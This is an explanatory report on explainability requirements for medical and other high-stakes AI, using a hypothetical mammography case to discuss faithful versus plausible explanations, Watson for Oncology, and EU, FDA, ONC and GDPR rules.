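# Explainability requirements for AI in cancer care and other high-stakes decisions

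## What it means to explain a model, and who asks for it

Explainability in artificial intelligence is the extent to which people can find out why a system produced a particular output. It became urgent when hospitals, courts and lenders began using models that give a score without reasons. Cancer care is a good place to study it because a biopsy often later shows whether the model was right.

In a hypothetical case, a 55-year-old woman's screening mammogram shows a mass with a spiky edge. Radiologists call this edge spiculated, which the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines as a margin with lines radiating from the mass. A model given the same images estimates an 85% chance of cancer. The radiologist now has to decide whether to send her for a biopsy, in which a needle removes a little tissue for laboratory testing, or to repeat the mammogram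 in six months.

The US reporting form advises follow-up when the likelihood of malignancy is 2% or less, and biopsy when it is higher. At 2%, 49 of every 50 biopsies would find nothing malignant, so the rule in effect treats leaving a cancer to grow as about 49 times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. A spiculated mass is normally well above 2% before any model is used, and an estimate of 85% leads to the same biopsy as an estimate of 30%. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a mammography model that gives reasons for its predictions, concludes that a bare prediction of "malignant" or "benign" is not useful as a decision aid in this setting.

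### Where the 85% comes from

*Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at New York University built an early model of this kind. The basic method is still used. The team collected 229,426 screening exams, about a million images, from 141,473 patients. Where a patient had a biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram, they used the pathology report to label any cancer or benign finding in each breast. Where no biopsy matched, they labelled both breasts as free of findings.

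The network takes in the brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, and outputs a probability. The multipliers are its parameters. During training, a program feeds in an exam, compares the output with the label, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters and test the network on exams it was not trained on.

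No one tells the network what a spicule is during this procedure. The label records that a breast contained cancer, but not why a radiologist suspected it. Wu and colleagues also had radiologists mark where the biopsied lesions were, which improved the model, but the marks didn't record why the lesions looked suspicious. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, criticize models with "millions of parameters and no intrinsic transparency". Secrecy is only sometimes the cause. Wu and colleagues published their parameters, but a radiologist could read every one without finding any that means "the edge is spiky", because training doesn't give individual parameters a medical meaning.

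A network learns to use any feature that helps it match the labels, including features unrelated to disease. Suppose the woman's hospital sends its worrying cases to a newer scanner. Traces of that scanner in the image would then correlate with cancer in the data, and the network could reach 85% partly by using them. The scanner would be a confounder, meaning something that correlates with the diagnosis in the data but isn't a medical sign of it. Barnett and colleagues name equipment type as a typical confounder and warn that a model that relies on it would probably fail elsewhere. Confounders can also come from sources other than equipment, as developers found with a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective.

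The usual measures of accuracy reveal a model's reliance on a confounder only if the test patients come from somewhere the confounder is absent. The most common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues' model reached 0.895, so it would score a breast with cancer above one without it about nine times in ten. Among breasts that had been biopsied, the group the woman of 55 is about to join, the AUC fell to 0.850. Someone must also choose a cut-off to turn scores into a yes or no, and two more numbers describe the results. Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. If both are 90%, the model flags 90 of 100 women with cancer and clears 90 of 100 without it. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

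Given these two numbers, even a "clear" from the model can do little for this patient without an explanation. Suppose the radiologist has seen the spiky edge and puts the patient's chance of cancer at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. A "clear" multiplies those odds by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. The new odds are 1 to 6, a chance of about 14%, which is seven times the threshold for biopsy. With the same specificity, sensitivity would have to reach almost 99% before a "clear" could spare her the biopsy. The calculation also overstates what a "clear" can do, because it assumes that the radiologist and the model make mistakes independently, although both work from the same image.

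The result could tip the decision for a woman whose mass has a 1% or 3% chance of being cancer, and in screening a score can matter a good deal even without an explanation. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial of additional MRI scans for women who had negative mammograms but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Those who had the scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower.

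Of every 1,000 American women screened, clinics call back 100 to 150 and recommend biopsy to 10 to 30, according to figures cited by Wu and colleagues. Only 20–40% of those biopsies find cancer. A model that could safely spare some of the other women an unnecessary biopsy would be useful, but radiologists would have to trust it enough to forgo a biopsy that the rule recommends.

### Two kinds of explanation

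Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, set out the choice that has shaped the debate since, between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model from the start. A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it computes its output. For the woman of 55, it might first classify the edge of the mass as spiculated (spiky), then estimate the chance of cancer from that and a few other named features. The radiologist could check the first step and reject the result if the "spikes" were strands of normal tissue crossing in the picture.

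Such a model depends on a vocabulary that can change. ACR (2025) dropped the term "microlobulated" for the margin of a mass and now classifies such margins as "indistinct". A model built on the 2013 edition of the manual could therefore give its reasons in a term that the current edition no longer uses.

The other remedy is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output produced by a separate procedure after training. For this patient, it might be a heat map laid over the mammogram with the mass in red. Rudin objects that such an account cannot match the model fully, because if it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Her example is a court risk model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and makes no direct use of race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the data, a second model could mimic the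 predictions fairly well with the rule that a defendant will be arrested "because they are black". That rule would fit the outputs but misdescribe how the first model arrived at them.

The rule lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A heat map that highlights the spicules is highly plausible, but if the 85% came from traces of the scanner, the map is unfaithful, and the radiologist cannot tell by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who stress this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful account of a risk score for the real one, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They add that people should not be asked to rate faithfulness by eye,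 because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

They disagree with Rudin on what to do about it. They argue that every explanation loses something, so a counter-example can always be found, and that it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. They also want "inherently interpretable" models to face the same tests rather than be taken on trust. This position seems sounder, though the tests have problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

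### Four parties with different questions

The radiologist wants a reason to accept or overrule the score. Suppose the woman had surgery on that breast six years ago. Scars can look spiculated, so the radiologist needs to know whether the 85% already accounts for the scar and, if not, how much to lower it. Rudin raises the same problem about black boxes in general, because people often have information that the database lacks and can't tell how to combine it with a number when they can't see what went into it.

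The patient has to consent to the biopsy, and perhaps later to treatment. In *Beyond Explainability*, an essay for the ethics centre at Santa Clara University, Hackstadt argues that a clinician who justifies treatment by a black box cannot obtain fully informed consent, because the clinician cannot explain how the model reached its prediction. This argument is too strong for the woman of 55, whose spiculated mass justifies a biopsy with or without the model. People also consent to many treatments because there is evidence that they work, without an explanation of how. The argument is stronger when the model's output is the only reason for a decision about her care, or when she wants to contest that decision. She then needs information she can check and dispute, such as a wrong date of birth or a scar missing from her record.

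A regulator has to judge whether a product is safe for many thousands of women, and an explanation of how it read one mammogram is little help with that. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered what to require of AI-based biomarkers. The panel classed sound reference diagnoses, performance and generalisability as essential, and explainability as only recommended. Innani and colleagues hold that explanations are not always strictly required but do much to build trust, especially in high-stakes decisions and while a technology is new.

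A court usually gets involved after the event, and it looks for someone to hold accountable. Bektaş and Gönen define accountability as an obligation of "models and their developers", but a court cannot question a model. A judge would want to know who chose the training data, who set the cut-off, who saw the output and what that person did next. The judge can find this in records, but not in an image of the pixels that influenced the output.

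The same heat map would do little for any of the four. It marks a mass that the radiologist had already found and could have shown the woman. The regulator sees only one case, and the court still doesn't know who was responsible. A large trial would serve the regulator far better, but it wouldn't help the radiologist with the scar. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) makes the general point that an explanation useful to a machine-learning expert may be of no practical use to a nurse practitioner or a regulator. An interpretable model comes closer to serving several of the four at once, because the radiologist can repeat its reasons to the patient and enter them in the record, but it would still need the trial.

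### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology did much to feed the demand for explanations, although it supplied a kind of explanation itself. IBM sold it to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. Staff entered a patient's details, and the program returned treatments marked green, orange or red, along with published studies supporting them. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, describes the experience of Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. When Kang entered a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson would sometimes recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug normally reserved for cancer that has spread there. The study it cited was of patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and Kang could not find out why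 the program had chosen the drug.

The reporters found that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the program on their own treatment preferences, and that its recommendations rested on that training alone. A separate search then found studies to accompany them. The studies were a post-hoc explanation in the strict sense. They looked plausible at a glance but were unfaithful, because they had played no part in producing the advice. Kang noticed the mismatch because he knew the field. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. An oncologist in Florida said the attached articles gave him more confidence in a chemotherapy his team had already chosen.

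A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) reported more serious problems, drawing on internal IBM slides. According to the slides, the cause was Watson's training, in which one or two doctors for each type of cancer used invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this was a system test and involved no real patient, and the slides mention no harm to anyone. Morris (2018) reported in Fortune that IBM disputed that the account was accurate or timely.

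The taxane case shows that the evidence on the screen could have little to do with the source of the advice, though the case relies on one surgeon's account and does not show that the drug would have harmed anyone. A short, faithful explanation would have been that a few specialists in New York prefer this treatment, and Kang could have taken that into account.

Hospitals, regulators and courts can respond to such a product by requiring a model whose computation a person can follow, or they can accept any model that comes with an explanation. The second option is much easier for a developer who has already built a black box. The law now requires explanations for some medical software and for some decisions about credit and liberty. Developers may try to meet these requirements with either kind of model, and the question is which they will choose.

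## What health regulators require of medical software

A regulator can require a developer to document a model or to explain a single output. Documentation is the same for every patient and covers matters such as the model's purpose, the patients whose data trained it and its error rates in tests. An explanation concerns one result, such as the 85% chance of cancer that a model gave the 55-year-old woman with the spiky mass. If the documentation shows that the training data included almost no women with surgical scars, the radiologist has reason to be wary of the score for any woman who has had breast surgery, but still can't tell whether the scar raised this woman's score.

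The main European and American rules mostly require documentation, and where they go further, their wording gives developers considerable discretion. The common claim that regulators require explainable AI confuses documentation with explainability.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, which include the regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood or tissue). Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product.

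A program that looks for cancer in mammograms meets both conditions. The device regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. From that class upward, a manufacturer cannot certify its own product and must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess manufacturers. Only a narrow group of self-certified devices may be exempt. Classification depends on the product's medical purpose and risk, not on how hard the model is to follow, so a score that a computer learned from patient data using five named features is in the same category as a network with millions of parameters.

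Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make its operation transparent enough for deployers, in this case hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. Two further requirements come closer to explaining a single output, though both are qualified by the words "where applicable". The instructions must describe any technical means the system has of providing information that helps explain its output, and they must give information that helps the deployer interpret that output.

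The Act does not define "interpret". On a narrow reading, a radiologist can interpret a score of 85% if the instructions state that about 85 of every 100 women with that score in testing had cancer. On a broader reading, the radiologist must also be able to find out what in the image produced the score. The words "where applicable" favour the narrow reading, because a provider whose system cannot explain its outputs has nothing to describe under that item.

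Article 14 gives some support to the broader one. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when their own judgement or other evidence should prevail. A radiologist who cannot tell whether the 85% already accounts for the scar can override it, but has little basis for deciding whether to. The article mentions "interpretation tools" only as an example of what providers should take into account.

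An interpretable model has a modest advantage under these two articles because its provider can point to the named features as the means of interpretation. A black box with a heat map could probably comply too, and would cost less for a company that already owns the black box. Neither article requires evidence that the heat map is faithful. Technical standards might eventually add such a test, but Taylor Wessing notes that the necessary standards and guidance were not ready, which is one reason legislators postponed the duties.

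Device makers have until 2 August 2028 to comply with Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, extended it by a year, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until the new deadline, cancer-imaging software in Europe does not have to comply with those articles, but it must still meet the device regulations' own requirements for clinical evidence and instructions. High-risk systems outside regulated products, including those for the administration of justice and for access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027.

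Two trade associations, MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, asked that device makers be allowed to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed a similar amendment. Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise kept devices under both device law and the AI Act, but gave the Commission power to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. The compromise also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves efficiency is no longer high-risk merely because it is part of a device, unless its failure would endanger health. The narrower definition does not help the maker of a mammography program, because the program is itself the regulated product.

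A revision of the device regulations may still give the industry what it wanted. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in COM(2025) 1023, to make device law the primary framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Assessors would check the AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. According to Taylor Wessing, the text was still a proposal shortly after the Omnibus agreement of May 2026. If Parliament and Council adopt it before August 2028, the AI Act's Articles 13 and 14 may never apply in full to cancer software.

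### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them. In short, its maker must intend it:

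1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a monitoring device;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information;
3. to support a health professional, or make recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

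Criterion 4 is the closest thing in US device law to a requirement for explanations, and it works as an incentive. A company can sell its software without FDA review if the software shows doctors the basis for its recommendations and meets the other three criteria. Much of what FDA recommends for meeting Criterion 4 is general documentation rather than explanations of individual outputs. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should give the professional relevant information about the individual patient, along with other things known and unknown, which would include a missing test result.

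The criterion favours software that applies published guidelines. For example, a program might recommend a drug because the patient's tumour has a certain receptor and a guideline names the drug for such tumours. The program can display both facts, and an oncologist can check them in a minute. The maker of a black box trained on hospital records has no such guideline to cite. Covington notes that FDA repeatedly insists on "well-understood and accepted sources" but that the agency does not address tools that use proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. FDA presented the January 2026 revision as being about AI, but the guidance doesn't discuss how AI products could meet the criteria.

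A product could appear to meet criterion 4 without giving doctors the real basis of its advice. Doctors using Watson for Oncology could independently review the studies it displayed, but those studies had played no part in its recommendations. They would have learned more from an honest, plain-language account of how it was trained, which is the kind of documentation FDA recommends.

The woman's mammography model cannot qualify for the exemption because it analyses a medical image, which fails criterion 1. An interpretable model would fail for the same reason, so the exemption gives developers of image-reading software no reason to prefer an interpretable design.

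The 2026 guidance adds an example of software that drafts a summary and a specific diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings. FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules against such software if a professional reviews the result and the software meets the other criteria. A program that recommends a biopsy after reading "spiculated mass" in the radiologist's report might therefore avoid FDA review, but one that finds the spicules in the image itself could not.

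### What changed in January 2026

FDA's 2022 guidance read the statute's word "recommendations" as plural, so software had to offer a list of options even where only one made clinical sense. Under the new version, FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls this a significant departure. Covington is more cautious, pointing out that FDA has kept its reading of the statute and promised only not to enforce it. This matters to companies planning products because an agency can withdraw such a promise more easily than Congress can change a law.

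The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. Cooley gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. Under the guidance, software that predicts a patient's response to treatment still counts as a device. This would include many tools that help oncologists choose a therapy.

A third change concerns urgent decisions. FDA considered urgency under criterion 3 in 2022 but now places it under criterion 4, reasoning that a professional may have no time to review the basis of a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, FDA will also consider how much the software automates the decision, though a leftover passage in the new guidance still places urgency under criterion 3, perhaps by oversight. Cooley, which advises software companies, objects that FDA supports its concern about automation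 bias only with a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The objection is fair, because FDA could have cited research with doctors.

FDA issued the revision on 6 January without a formal comment period and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The revision also puts more weight on usability than the 2022 version did. Developers should present the details that matter to the decision first and avoid overloading the professional. This conflicts with fuller disclosure, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient may have no use for an exhaustive account of an algorithm, but a short one may omit a fact that would have changed the doctor's mind.

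### What FDA reviews in imaging software

Imaging software has to go through FDA review. The federal regulation for programs that detect and characterise lesions in medical images, 21 CFR 892.2090, requires the maker to describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations. The maker must also test the software alone and show that it improves doctors' reading of the images. The label must include instructions, warnings about situations where the software may fail, and a summary of the tests. These requirements don't oblige the maker to explain individual results, such as why the software gave a particular mammogram a score of 85%.

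The FDA's separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, also focuses on documentation and includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary of a model. Guidance of this kind contains recommendations, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

A black box and an interpretable model can both pass such a review if they perform well. In practice, this favours whichever type a company can build more cheaply to a given accuracy. The review is useful because someone qualified judges evidence about many patients. Whether such trials can replace an explanation depends partly on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

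### A label for predictive tools in health records

Hospitals also use many predictive tools inside the software that stores patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification scheme for that software, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

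From January 2025, HTI-1 required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients;
- its known risks;
- its training data;
- how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it;
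- the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied. People compared the required documentation to a nutrition label. The label contained only general documentation, so a nurse who opened it for a sepsis alert would have seen the same text for every patient. The rule required a complete label for black-box models and simple scores alike, and did not favor either design.

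On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes both the label and the risk-management duty from 28 December 2026. In the text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents it as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC had originally proposed to cut 34. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), ONC kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had planned to drop, but still removed the label.

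### The argument over the label

The agency, then called ASTP/ONC, gave its reasons in the proposed rule (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It cited a presidential order to review AI regulations and made four further arguments. First, developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and the agency knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. Second, the benefits it had forecast, including savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone, were not appearing. Third, the label requirement applied only to developers of certified software, not to competitors outside the scheme. Fourth, developers thought the requirements slowed innovation.

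The first argument is fairly convincing about clinicians but weaker about hospitals' buyers and safety committees. The proposal came less than a year after the labels first appeared, and a hospital that rejects a tool after reading its label has little reason to publish its decision. The agency relied on a letter from the developers' trade group, the Electronic Health Record Association, for what developers had reported. The EHR Association (2026) later said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations.

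Hospitals, however, told the American Hospital Association that the label was one of the few standards that gave them information for choosing and installing AI tools, according to *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, called the requirements "the only enforceable transparency baseline" for AI in physicians' daily work, Healthcare Dive reports. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed removing the requirements, some arguing that the label's real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams.

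The California Department of Justice (2026) cited evidence from an inquiry into hospitals that began in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' own assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how the vendors had built them. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The department argued that if some hospitals found the cards hard to use, the agency should improve them.

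This evidence shows that hospitals wanted such information, but the inquiry began before the label existed and the survey covered what members valued. Neither measured how often anyone used a label to reject or correct a tool, so both sides lacked the most important figure. The agency could have asked hospitals to report it for a year before deciding. Its complaint about uneven treatment is sound, but supports extending the label to everyone as much as abolishing it. The agency acknowledged that it lacked the authority to impose a single policy on all similar products.

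After 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to write them into its contract with the vendor. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not have the bargaining power or the staff. Many of the tools also fall outside FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the federal rule against discrimination is then the only federal safeguard left for them. Criterion 4 still applies to a tool that relies on the decision-support exemption, but FDA does not check before sale that a doctor can review the tool's reasoning.

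### Do regulators require explainable AI?

Part of the confusion comes from the word "explainability". In a footnote, the California Department of Justice reports that ONC used it to mean developers' ability to say in plain language how they intend people to use their models. By that definition, a model with clear instructions for use is explainable even if nobody knows how it reached any of its outputs. The table compares what each text requires for an individual patient's result.

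| Text | What triggers it | Who gets the information | Explanation of one output | Design it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from August 2028 | A medical AI product that needs outside assessment | Hospitals and their staff | Possibly, depending on the meaning of "interpret" | Interpretable models slightly; a heat map may be enough |
| FDA exemption for decision support | A maker's wish to avoid device review, for software that reads no images | The health professional | In part, as the basis of a recommendation | Software that applies published guidelines |
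| FDA review of imaging software | Analysis of medical images to find and characterise lesions | FDA, and users through the label | No | Whichever performs well in tests |
| HTI-1 label, until 28 December 2026 | A predictive tool supplied with certified record software | Users of the record software | No | Neither |

The claim is therefore wrong for American cancer-imaging software and only arguable for European software. It is closest to the truth for American decision support that reads no images, although a company can choose FDA review instead. None of the four texts expressly requires a developer to show that an explanation is faithful. They are addressed to companies and hospitals, so a patient who wants reasons has to rely on data-protection law or, for some systems, Article 86 of the AI Act.

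Documentation can still reveal faults that an explanation of one output would miss. The California letter describes a 2019 study in Science by Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A faithful explanation of one Black patient's low score might have listed low past spending and few hospital visits, which would have looked reasonable to a doctor. One line of documentation stating that the model predicts cost would have given a hospital considering the software a reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

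## What patients, defendants and courts can demand

People in Europe who want reasons for a decision about them rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations use personal data since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and, "at least in those cases", obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

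Neither article mentions an explanation, but Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own, so scholars disagreed about whether the right existed.

Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, thought the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble. They read Article 15 as requiring a company to explain only how its system works in general, which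 it could do before making any decision. On this reading, a patient could learn what kind of images a mammography model takes in, but not why it gave her a score of 85%.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and help them use their other rights. They also rejected the sharp line between a system and its decisions. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows how it works and what data went in can work out why it made a decision. With a black box, unlike a short credit formula, this is possible only in principle.

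### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and CK asked how that assessment worked.

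A phone company turned a woman down as unable to afford ten euros. Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had scored her credit. The firm argued in court that a trade secret excused it from saying more. It lost in 2019 but still gave her nothing further. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit, despite the phone company's refusal. A Vienna court, which had to enforce the 2019 decision, saw clear signs that the firm's information was untrue.

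That court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

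The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. Its main reason was that the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article, an approach close to the one Selbst and Powles had proposed.

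The Court requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. It did not adopt the expert's list. Handing over a formula or describing every computational step does not meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand either. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the company used that data.

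The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that an explanation be faithful, not merely plausible. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result behind the refusal, if that differed from the result it had described to CK. But the judgment contains no test of faithfulness. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, and the CJEU replied that she could check her own data under a separate part of Article 15. She could therefore correct a wrong date of birth, but without other people's scores she would struggle to tell if the explanation was false.

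A court or regulator is better placed to find out whether an explanation is correct. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance to avoid disclosing technical details. This is sensible advice, but a company could follow it and still give a wrong explanation, and the person who receives it may never have grounds to complain.

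### When a doctor makes the decision

The right is of limited use to the woman of 55, because a radiologist decides whether to recommend her biopsy. But organisations cannot avoid their duty to explain under the GDPR merely by adding a human at the end. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explains. By the same reasoning, a hospital might owe patients an explanation if its doctors nearly always followed a model's suggestions, as the doctors in Mongolia did with Watson. However, a radiologist who has seen the spiky edge and would order the biopsy anyway does not draw strongly on the 85%.

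Article 22 also allows solely automated decisions that use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to leave decisions to doctors, but if the doctor really decides, the patient probably has no right to an explanation of the score. She can still ask for the data the hospital holds about her. That should include the 85% score, since the CJEU treated CK's credit profile as something CK could obtain. She might then find that her file omits her earlier surgery, but she would not learn how the scar affected the score.

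Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but it does not cover cancer-imaging software. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, even if a human takes the decision, and the person affected believes that the decision harms their health, safety or rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients and some tools that assess the risk of reoffending, while cancer-imaging software comes under Annex I. Even a patient who went through automated emergency triage could demand only an account of the part the system played, which may be less than an account of how it reached her score.

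### Proposed changes to the GDPR

As of early December 2026, Article 22 is unchanged since 2018, but lawmakers are considering a change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify EU data law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that automation could become the default in areas such as credit and employment.

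The Council, which represents the member states, first dropped the rewrite (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Part of it seems to have returned in a compromise text of 21 May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A recital in that text would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament has no position yet, and the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament should settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations can start only after that.

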